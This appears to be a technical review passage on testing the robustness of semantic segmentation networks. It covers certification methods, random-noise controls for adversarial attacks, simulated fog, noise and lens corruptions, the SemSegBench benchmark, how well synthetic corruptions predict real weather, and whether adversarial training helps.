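Abstentions are most common at the edges of objects, where the predicted class often varies between noisy copies of the image. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) found that SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of boundary pixels in Cityscapes and 5.1% of other pixels. Instead of abstaining, their method can certify a broader class, such as "vehicle" when predictions are split between car and truck. It uses a separate set of noisy copies to choose the level of detail, so the choice doesn't bias the test.

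This lowered abstentions from 7.3% to 5.2% on Cityscapes and from 21.7% to 14.2% on COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes. Anani and colleagues score broad labels lower because they are less informative. With 19 classes, a correct label that covers four of them scores 1 − log 4/log 19, or about 0.53 out of 1.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, certify robustness without sampling. They build a network whose output can change by at most L times the l2 norm of the input change, so a correctly classified pixel with margin M has a certified radius of M/(√2 · L).

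Their method also accounts for the perturbation being shared by all pixels. To change the labels of several pixels, an attack needs a squared size of at least the sum of those pixels' squared radii. Suppose three pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09. An attack of size 0.1 might change any one of them, but not all three, because 0.06² + 0.08² + 0.09² is more than 0.1². The certificate therefore allows for at most two errors.

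On 1024 × 1024 Cityscapes images, this network had a certified accuracy of 77.3% at a radius of 0.17 and took about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify reached 84.8% with a different network but took about 63 seconds. Massena and colleagues counted abstentions as errors, which is fair if a vehicle needs a label for every pixel.

They also attacked their networks on 500 pet photographs. As the budget grew, the gap widened between the accuracy under attack and the certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. This is partly because the certificate allows for any output change of a given size, including changes that no input could produce.

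### Designing a random control

A random control should match the attack in everything except the optimisation. Matching the l-infinity budget alone isn't enough, because uniform noise within 8/255 has a root-mean-square change of 4.6 brightness steps, while an attack with the same budget can come close to 8. A tester can match both the maximum and the root-mean-square change by randomly flipping the sign of each value in the attack's perturbation. This also keeps the largest changes in the same places, unlike the shuffling used to test DAG. Clipping to the valid brightness range can alter the sizes of the changes, so the tester should compare them after clipping.

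Independent sign flips also destroy any coarse pattern in the perturbation, leaving fine noise that a network may average out more easily. A perturbation optimised for an unrelated image is a useful second control because it keeps the texture typical of an attack. If it does much more damage than the sign-flipped version, part of the attack's effect comes from patterns that work on many images.

A random-noise control for an adversarial patch has to cover the same pixels and go through the same changes of perspective and lighting. Testers should score both patches only on the pixels outside them, as Rossolini and colleagues did.

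Testers should also use several random draws and report their average and spread. This is especially important for patches and universal perturbations, because a single random patch tested on 500 images is still one random pattern, and its colours may be unusually harmful or harmless. If the attacker keeps the best of five restarts, the control should also include the best of five random draws. In the linear model, choosing the best draw makes noise only slightly more harmful, since even the best of 1,000 draws shifts the margin by only about 3.2 times the typical amount.

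Tests with larger noise can reveal weaknesses that noise of the same size as the attack would miss. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) drew random perturbations from a ball with five times the l2 radius of the smallest successful attack on each image. Ford and colleagues used noise to check several published defences that had only hidden the gradients from attackers. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise over ten trials at each noise level. The check is not conclusive, because they also found an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits that resisted small perturbations better but was no more accurate in noise.

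## Benchmarks that set attacks beside weather, blur and sensor corruptions

A camera on a car has to work in fog, snow and darkness, and with dirt on the lens. Labelled photographs of these conditions are scarce, so most benchmarks simulate them on clean images that already have labels. The labels usually stay valid, because fog changes how a street looks but not where its objects are.

Kamann and Rother brought this approach to semantic segmentation on a large scale in 2019. They took most of their 19 corruptions from a set that Hendrycks and Dietterich made for image classifiers, which covers noise, blur, weather and digital effects at five severity levels. They found some of these corruptions unrealistic and added their own models of camera noise, lens blur and geometric distortion.

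### Fog from depth and scattered light

Fog droplets scatter light from the scene away from the camera, and they also scatter daylight towards it. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSpring*, simulated fog with the Koschmieder model, which describes both effects. If the fog removes light at a rate β per metre, the share that survives a distance d is

t = e^(−βd)

Let A be the brightness of very dense fog. Each thin layer of fog at distance s adds a little light in proportion to βA, and a share e^(−βs) of that light reaches the camera. Adding up the layers between the camera and an object gives

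∫₀^d βA e^(−βs) ds = (1 − e^(−βd))A = (1 − t)A

An object with brightness J in clear air therefore appears with brightness

I = tJ + (1 − t)A

Suppose β is 0.03 and A is 0.8, and a pedestrian in a dark coat (J = 0.2) stands in front of a wall (J = 0.4). Without fog, the coat and the wall differ by 51 of the 255 brightness steps. At 20 metres, t is 0.55, so the coat appears at 0.47 and the wall at 0.58, a difference of 28 steps. At 60 metres, t is 0.17 and the difference is only about 8 steps. At that distance the fog has brightened the coat by 128 steps, but it has brightened the wall too.

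The model needs the distance to every pixel. Oei and colleagues estimated it from pairs of images taken side by side, using

Z = f · B / D

where Z is the depth, f the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras, and D the shift of a point between the two images. The fog in Hendrycks and Dietterich's set works on a single image and ignores depth. It lays a random, cloud-like haze over the picture, so a nearby car can lose as much contrast as a distant one.

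### Sensor noise that depends on brightness

A sensor counts photons, and a count that averages n varies by about √n. A bright pixel with 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%, while a dark pixel with 100 photons varies by about 10, or 10%. Cameras also compress bright tones when they store an image, which makes the noise in dark areas more visible. Ordinary Gaussian noise, by contrast, is equally strong everywhere.

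Kamann and Rother imitated this behaviour with

I_noisy,c = log₂( 2^(I_c) + w · (N_lum + N_c) )

where I_c is the stored value of colour channel c on a scale from 0 to 1, and w sets the severity. N_lum and N_c are random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The first is the same for all three channels of a pixel and produces grey noise, while the second differs between channels and produces coloured noise. The power of 2 converts the stored value to a scale that they treat as linear in light, and the logarithm converts the result back.

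For small w, the standard deviation of the stored value is about

√2 · w / (ln 2 · 2^(I_c))

At w = 0.05, this is 26 brightness steps for a black pixel and 13 for a white one. The formula makes dark areas noisier, as in real photographs, but it doesn't follow photon statistics. It adds equally strong noise to all pixels on the linear scale, so the noise depends on brightness only because of the logarithm, and black is never more than about twice as noisy as white.

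### Lens aberrations

Lens imperfections and slight diffraction spread each point of light into a small spot, called the point spread function. The recorded image is the sharp image blurred with that spot. Kamann and Rother used optical design software to generate three such functions, which blur the image more towards its edges. They also distorted images as a wide-angle lens does. This moves the objects, so they had to distort the label maps in the same way.

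Their lens blur barely affected most networks, but stronger aberrations do. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Imaging for Machine Perception*, simulated very simple lenses, such as those for phones, drones and augmented reality glasses. They described how a lens distorts a light wave by the phase function

Φ = Σ C_nm Z_nm

where the Z_nm are Zernike polynomials, standard shapes that correspond to errors such as defocus and astigmatism, and the coefficients C_nm set the strength of each. The coefficients depend on the viewing angle and on the colour of the light. A diffraction calculation converts the phase function into a point spread function for each angle and colour, and the simulation then blurs the image patch by patch.

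Jiang and colleagues drew the coefficients from ranges measured on real lenses, at four levels of severity, and report considerable damage to segmentation. The two studies agree if they are treated as tests of different cameras, since a network may cope well with a good automotive lens but badly with a single thin lens element.

### What Kamann and Rother found

The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes for four of the networks. MobileNet-V2 and Xception-71 are backbones of DeepLabV3+, and GSCNN is a network with a separate branch for object outlines. Each score is an average over the available severity levels, or over the first three levels for noise.

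| Corruption | MobileNet-V2 | Xception-71 | PSPNet | GSCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 78.6% | 78.8% | 80.9% |
| Lens blur | 70.5% | 76.4% | 76.9% | 80.3% |
| Defocus blur | 49.0% | 60.9% | 53.2% | 58.4% |
| Fog | 47.4% | 64.1% | 34.4% | 67.9% |
| Snow | 13.7% | 18.8% | 8.4% | 12.4% |
| JPEG compression | 27.2% | 40.2% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 6.4% | 14.9% | 11.0% | 5.5% |
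| Brightness-dependent noise | 26.9% | 50.2% | 32.4% | 29.7% |

Scores on clean images predict some of these results poorly. PSPNet and Xception-71 are almost equal on clean images but 30 points apart in fog. GSCNN is the best of the four in fog and the worst under Gaussian noise and JPEG compression. Kamann and Rother observed that corruptions that destroy texture, such as noise, snow and compression, often do more harm than those that largely preserve it, such as blur and brightness changes.

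Their finding that more accurate networks are usually more robust depends partly on the measure. They define degradation as 1 − mIoU and divide a network's degradation by that of MobileNet-V2. In snow, Xception-71's degradation is 81.2% and MobileNet-V2's is 86.3%, so the ratio is 94% and Xception-71 appears slightly more robust. But a high clean score also lowers this ratio. A relative version counts only the loss from the clean score. Xception-71 loses 59.8 points and MobileNet-V2 loses 58.3, which gives a ratio of 103%.

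Within the DeepLabV3+ family, the relative version usually improved with clean accuracy too, but among the other networks it became slightly worse. When Kamann and Rother replaced one module of the Xception-71 network with a version that an automated search had optimised for clean images, clean mIoU rose from 78.6% to 78.8%, but mIoU under Gaussian noise fell from 14.9% to 7.3%.

### SemSegBench: attacks and corruptions on the same networks

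Kamann and Rother left out adversarial attacks, which they considered typically unrealistic. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (May 2025) included both attacks and common corruptions in one segmentation benchmark, SemSegBench, with a companion for object detection. SemSegBench covers 76 trained models, from U-Net (2015) to recent transformers. It applies PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD with 20 steps each, and 15 of the common corruptions at severity 3.

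The benchmark reduces these results to two scores per model, the lowest mIoU under any attack and the lowest mIoU under any corruption. A model that scored 60% in fog and 11% in impulse noise would therefore have a corruption score of at most 11%. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that using averages instead leads to the same findings.

Under attacks with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, nearly all the models scored close to zero. These scores show that the models are not robust, but they can't be used to rank the models, because differences between scores this low mean little. For the same reason, the paper's results don't show whether robustness to these attacks correlates with robustness to corruptions.

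Under l2 attacks, the models kept enough accuracy to compare their l2 scores with their corruption scores. The main analysis describes the correlation between the two as "positive, but not strong", and concludes that each kind of robustness needs separate work. The paper's summary calls the correlations strong, but the appendix, like the main analysis, says that a high correlation is lacking. The cautious reading is safer because it comes from the passages that examine these two scores specifically.

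The l2 scores aren't evidence that models resist l2 attacks better in general, because the l2 and l-infinity budgets differ greatly. The paper lists the l2 budget as 64 and the step size as 0.1. In the benchmark's software settings, a budget of 8 means 8/255, so 64 probably means 64/255, or about 0.25. For an image of 512 × 512 pixels, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 permits an l2 norm of up to 27.8, about 110 times as much. If 64 was instead on the scale from 0 to 1, 20 steps of 0.1 could move the image by only 2, a small fraction of the budget.

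The l2 test's mildness may therefore be what makes it useful. An l-infinity attack at a quarter of a brightness step might separate the models as well. Scores at several perturbation budgets would show where each model begins to fail.

The architecture had a clearer effect on the corruption scores. Models with transformer backbones scored significantly better than those with convolutional ones, while having more parameters helped only a little. InternImage, a recent convolutional backbone, was among the best, but even its mIoU dropped considerably. In the benchmark's results for object detectors, robustness to attacks did not correlate with robustness to corruptions, although many corruption scores were so low that a correlation could hardly have appeared.

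### Are 20 steps enough?

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* justifies the limit of 20 steps by citing earlier studies that found 20 sufficient, particularly for comparing models. The argument holds for the ordinary models at 8/255, because their mIoU is already close to zero.

A substantial score after 20 attack steps is not enough to call a model robust. In the benchmark, Mask2Former, a transformer model that predicts whole masks instead of classifying each pixel separately, seemed slightly more robust than the others after 20 steps of PGD. A further test on ADE20K used 40 steps and a smaller budget of 2/255. Mask2Former then scored 0.35% mIoU and a small SegFormer scored 3.8%, reversing their ranking, though the change of budget may have contributed as well as the extra steps.

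Mask2Former had another advantage in the main comparison because its score comes from one attack, while the other models' scores are the lowest of three. The other two attacks, SegPGD and CosPGD, need a separate loss for each pixel, which Mask2Former doesn't provide. The paper cites Mask2Former's higher robustness as evidence that design matters more than size, but the 40-step test makes that example unconvincing.

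The problem is greater for adversarially trained networks. The benchmark's appendix lists a DDC-AT network that keeps 23.0% mIoU after ten steps of CosPGD at 8/255, whereas the stronger protocols reduced such networks to zero. Halmosi and colleagues found that no single attack was strongest on all models, so running one attack for longer would not fully solve the problem. A sensible compromise for a large benchmark would be to run 20 steps on every model, then a longer and more varied set of attacks on any that survive.

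### Synthetic corruptions and real bad weather

Synthetic corruptions are useful only if they predict something about real conditions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this with the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC). It contains labelled street scenes in real fog, rain and snow and at night, from regions similar to those in Cityscapes. They took networks trained on Cityscapes and measured each one's mIoU on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with synthetic corruptions at severity 3. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

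r = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_i − x̄)² · Σ (y_i − ȳ)² )

Here x_i and y_i are the synthetic and real scores of network i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all networks. The square of r is the share of the variation in the real scores that a straight line fitted to the data accounts for.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 | 58% |
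| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons, though not for every condition. Their results support this for snow and for the overall mean. The correlations for fog and night are weak, so the results don't support the paper's stronger remark that researchers need not photograph such conditions.

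Both weak results have plausible explanations. The synthetic fog ignores depth, while real fog hides distant objects first. The brightness corruption makes images brighter, but night makes them darker and adds sensor noise, headlights and reflections. SemSegBench also lists only about 26 models for Cityscapes, which limits how much one can infer. If those models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.349 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be close to zero or fairly strong. The uncertainty is probably greater, because several of the networks are different sizes of the same design.

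Correlation does not measure how close the synthetic and real scores are. If three networks score 40%, 50% and 60% on synthetic snow and 20%, 25% and 30% on real snow, r is 1, although every network scores half as high on real snow. A developer could use the synthetic test to choose the best of the three networks, but not to decide whether that network is safe for driving in snow.

A high correlation also doesn't prove that a corruption looks or acts like the real condition. Scores on synthetic frost correlated with scores in real fog much more strongly than scores on synthetic fog did. One reason may be that some networks are better at almost everything, which produces a correlation between any two difficult tests. To check for this, one could compare networks with similar clean scores, or remove the part of each score that clean accuracy predicts. If the correlation remained high, the synthetic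 test would provide information that the clean score doesn't.

Finally, these networks were trained on clean Cityscapes images. Training a network on synthetic snow will probably raise its score on synthetic snow, but the correlation across networks trained on clean images doesn't guarantee that it will handle real snow equally well.

### Corruptions that persist or move

Most of these tests corrupt each image separately. In a video, frost on the lens stays on the same pixels for minutes, while snowflakes fall through the scene and sensor noise changes with every frame. If a tester uses a new frost pattern for each frame, a method that combines several frames may look more robust than it is, because clear areas in one frame can fill in for hidden areas in another.

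Oei and colleagues built such differences into RobustSpring and distinguished three kinds of consistency. The benchmark applies 20 corruptions to Spring, a dataset of computer-generated videos from two side-by-side cameras.

- With consistency in time, a corruption develops smoothly from frame to frame. Frost follows one pattern on the left camera and another on the right.
- With consistency between cameras, both views change equally strongly, for example in brightness or contrast.
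- With consistency in depth, the corruption belongs to the three-dimensional scene. The simulation moves each snowflake or raindrop along a path and works out where each camera would see it.

Sensor noise changes with every frame. Averaging seven frames of a still scene would reduce independent noise by a factor of √7, or about 2.6, but would leave a patch of frost unchanged. If a segmentation network processes each frame separately, persistent frost can hide the same part of the road ahead for the whole drive.

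RobustSpring tests optical flow, stereo depth and scene flow (motion in three dimensions), not segmentation. All 17 models that Oei and colleagues ran on it were sensitive to corruptions, but how sensitive they were varied widely by corruption type. These results can't be carried over to segmentation, where a small error in a feature may leave the class unchanged.

The way they score robustness could carry over more easily. They compare a model's output on the corrupted image with its own output on the clean one, without using the correct answer:

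R = M[ f(I), f(I_corrupted) ]

where M measures the difference between the two outputs. For segmentation, M could be the share of pixels that change class. The score measures stability only, and a model that always gives the same output would do perfectly.

To make the corruptions comparable, Oei and colleagues adjusted each one until the image reached a set structural similarity to the original. The threshold was 0.7, where 1 means identical, but 0.2 for noise, which the measure penalizes much more heavily. This is better than choosing severity levels by eye, but it still relies on one formula for visual similarity. Two corruptions with equal similarity scores may not be equally common or dangerous on the road.

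### Does adversarial training help against corruptions?

No published study seems to test directly whether adversarially trained segmentation networks also hold up better under natural corruptions. SemSegBench reports results for these networks only under attack. Evidence from other tasks is mixed.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) tested image classifiers and found that ordinary l-infinity adversarial training can greatly reduce their robustness to common corruptions, especially fog and reduced contrast. Training against universal perturbations seemed to help slightly. According to the paper, these results conflict with two earlier studies, including one by Ford and colleagues that found an improvement on CIFAR-10.

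The strength of the training attack may explain some of this conflict. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) found that adversarial training with a well-chosen perturbation budget improved classifiers' accuracy on corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. Training with Gaussian noise worked less well, because a network trained at one noise level tends to specialise in it.

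The Koschmieder model makes the harm in fog plausible. At 60 metres in the earlier example, the pedestrian and the wall differ by only 8 brightness steps. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can remove a difference of up to 16 steps by darkening the brighter side of an edge and brightening the darker side. A network trained against such attacks may learn to ignore faint edges, which may be all that is visible of a distant pedestrian in fog. This would also explain why the budget matters, but none of these studies tests the explanation on segmentation.

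*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that its training method reduced average error under six corruptions, including snow, frost and two kinds of noise, compared with ordinary training and other adversarial methods. But the network plans a car's path from camera images, so the error measures the whole system and not its segmentation.

Adversarial training can also search over realistic changes instead of arbitrary pixel values, for example by looking for the most harmful snow that a model of snow can produce. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compared such methods on traffic-sign images. The adversarial version performed best overall, but adding randomly chosen snow or rain was almost as good at the highest severity and needed much less computation. The study covers one dataset and two corruptions.

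Non-adversarial training has been tested on segmentation directly. Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, blended half of the training images with their label maps, painted in random colours:

I_blended = α · I_painted + (1 − α) · I_original

The painted maps have no texture, so the network has to rely more on shape. With α ranging from 0.5 or 0.7 (depending on the network) to 0.99, this method beat ordinary training in 74% of the combinations of 16 corruptions and five backbones. The largest gains, up to 25 points of mIoU, were on noise. Training took only 2.5% longer.

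*Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (2024) notes that popular augmentation methods help segmentation less than they help classification. A gain in robustness to corruptions does not guarantee a gain under attack. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tested networks trained on images with altered styles against both corruptions and attacks. In many cases the results varied more under attack, and the paper suggests that such training controls adversarial robustness less reliably than robustness to corruptions.

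The missing experiment would be fairly easy, because Croce and colleagues have published their robust networks and Agnihotri and colleagues have already run ordinary networks on corrupted versions of PASCAL VOC and ADE20K. Someone could run the robust networks and ordinary ones of the same design on these images and compare the results for each corruption separately, since an average over all 15 could hide a gain on noise and a loss in fog.

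### Which test for which decision

The tests in this table answer different questions, so a good result in one row can't replace a test in another.

| Test | Question | What it omits | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size as an attack | Would any change of this size do the same damage? | Worst cases; weather and optics | Whether to attribute the damage to optimisation |
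| White-box attack | How many pixels can a fully informed attacker change within a budget? | How likely such an attack is; stronger attacks that the search missed | Whether to reject a claimed defence |
| Transfer attack | Does a perturbation from another network work on this one? | Better surrogates and losses | Whether secret weights are enough protection; a success shows that they are not |
| One perturbation on many video frames | Does the damage last as the scene changes? | Attackers who can adapt to each frame; often video compression | Whether to protect the video stream, and whether memory needs its own defence |
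| Printed patch | Does the pattern still work after printing, lighting and perspective? | The failure rate over all streets and drives | Whether a physical attack is feasible enough to investigate further |
| Synthetic corruptions | Which network loses least under each simulated condition? | Attackers; errors in the simulation | Which network to shortlist, and which real conditions to record first |
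| Real adverse conditions | How well does the network work in recorded fog, rain, snow or darkness? | Places and conditions outside the dataset; the effect of one factor alone | In which conditions to allow or restrict use |
| Corruptions consistent over time | Does the output stay stable when frost persists or snow moves? | Accuracy, if the score measures only stability | How to combine information from several frames |
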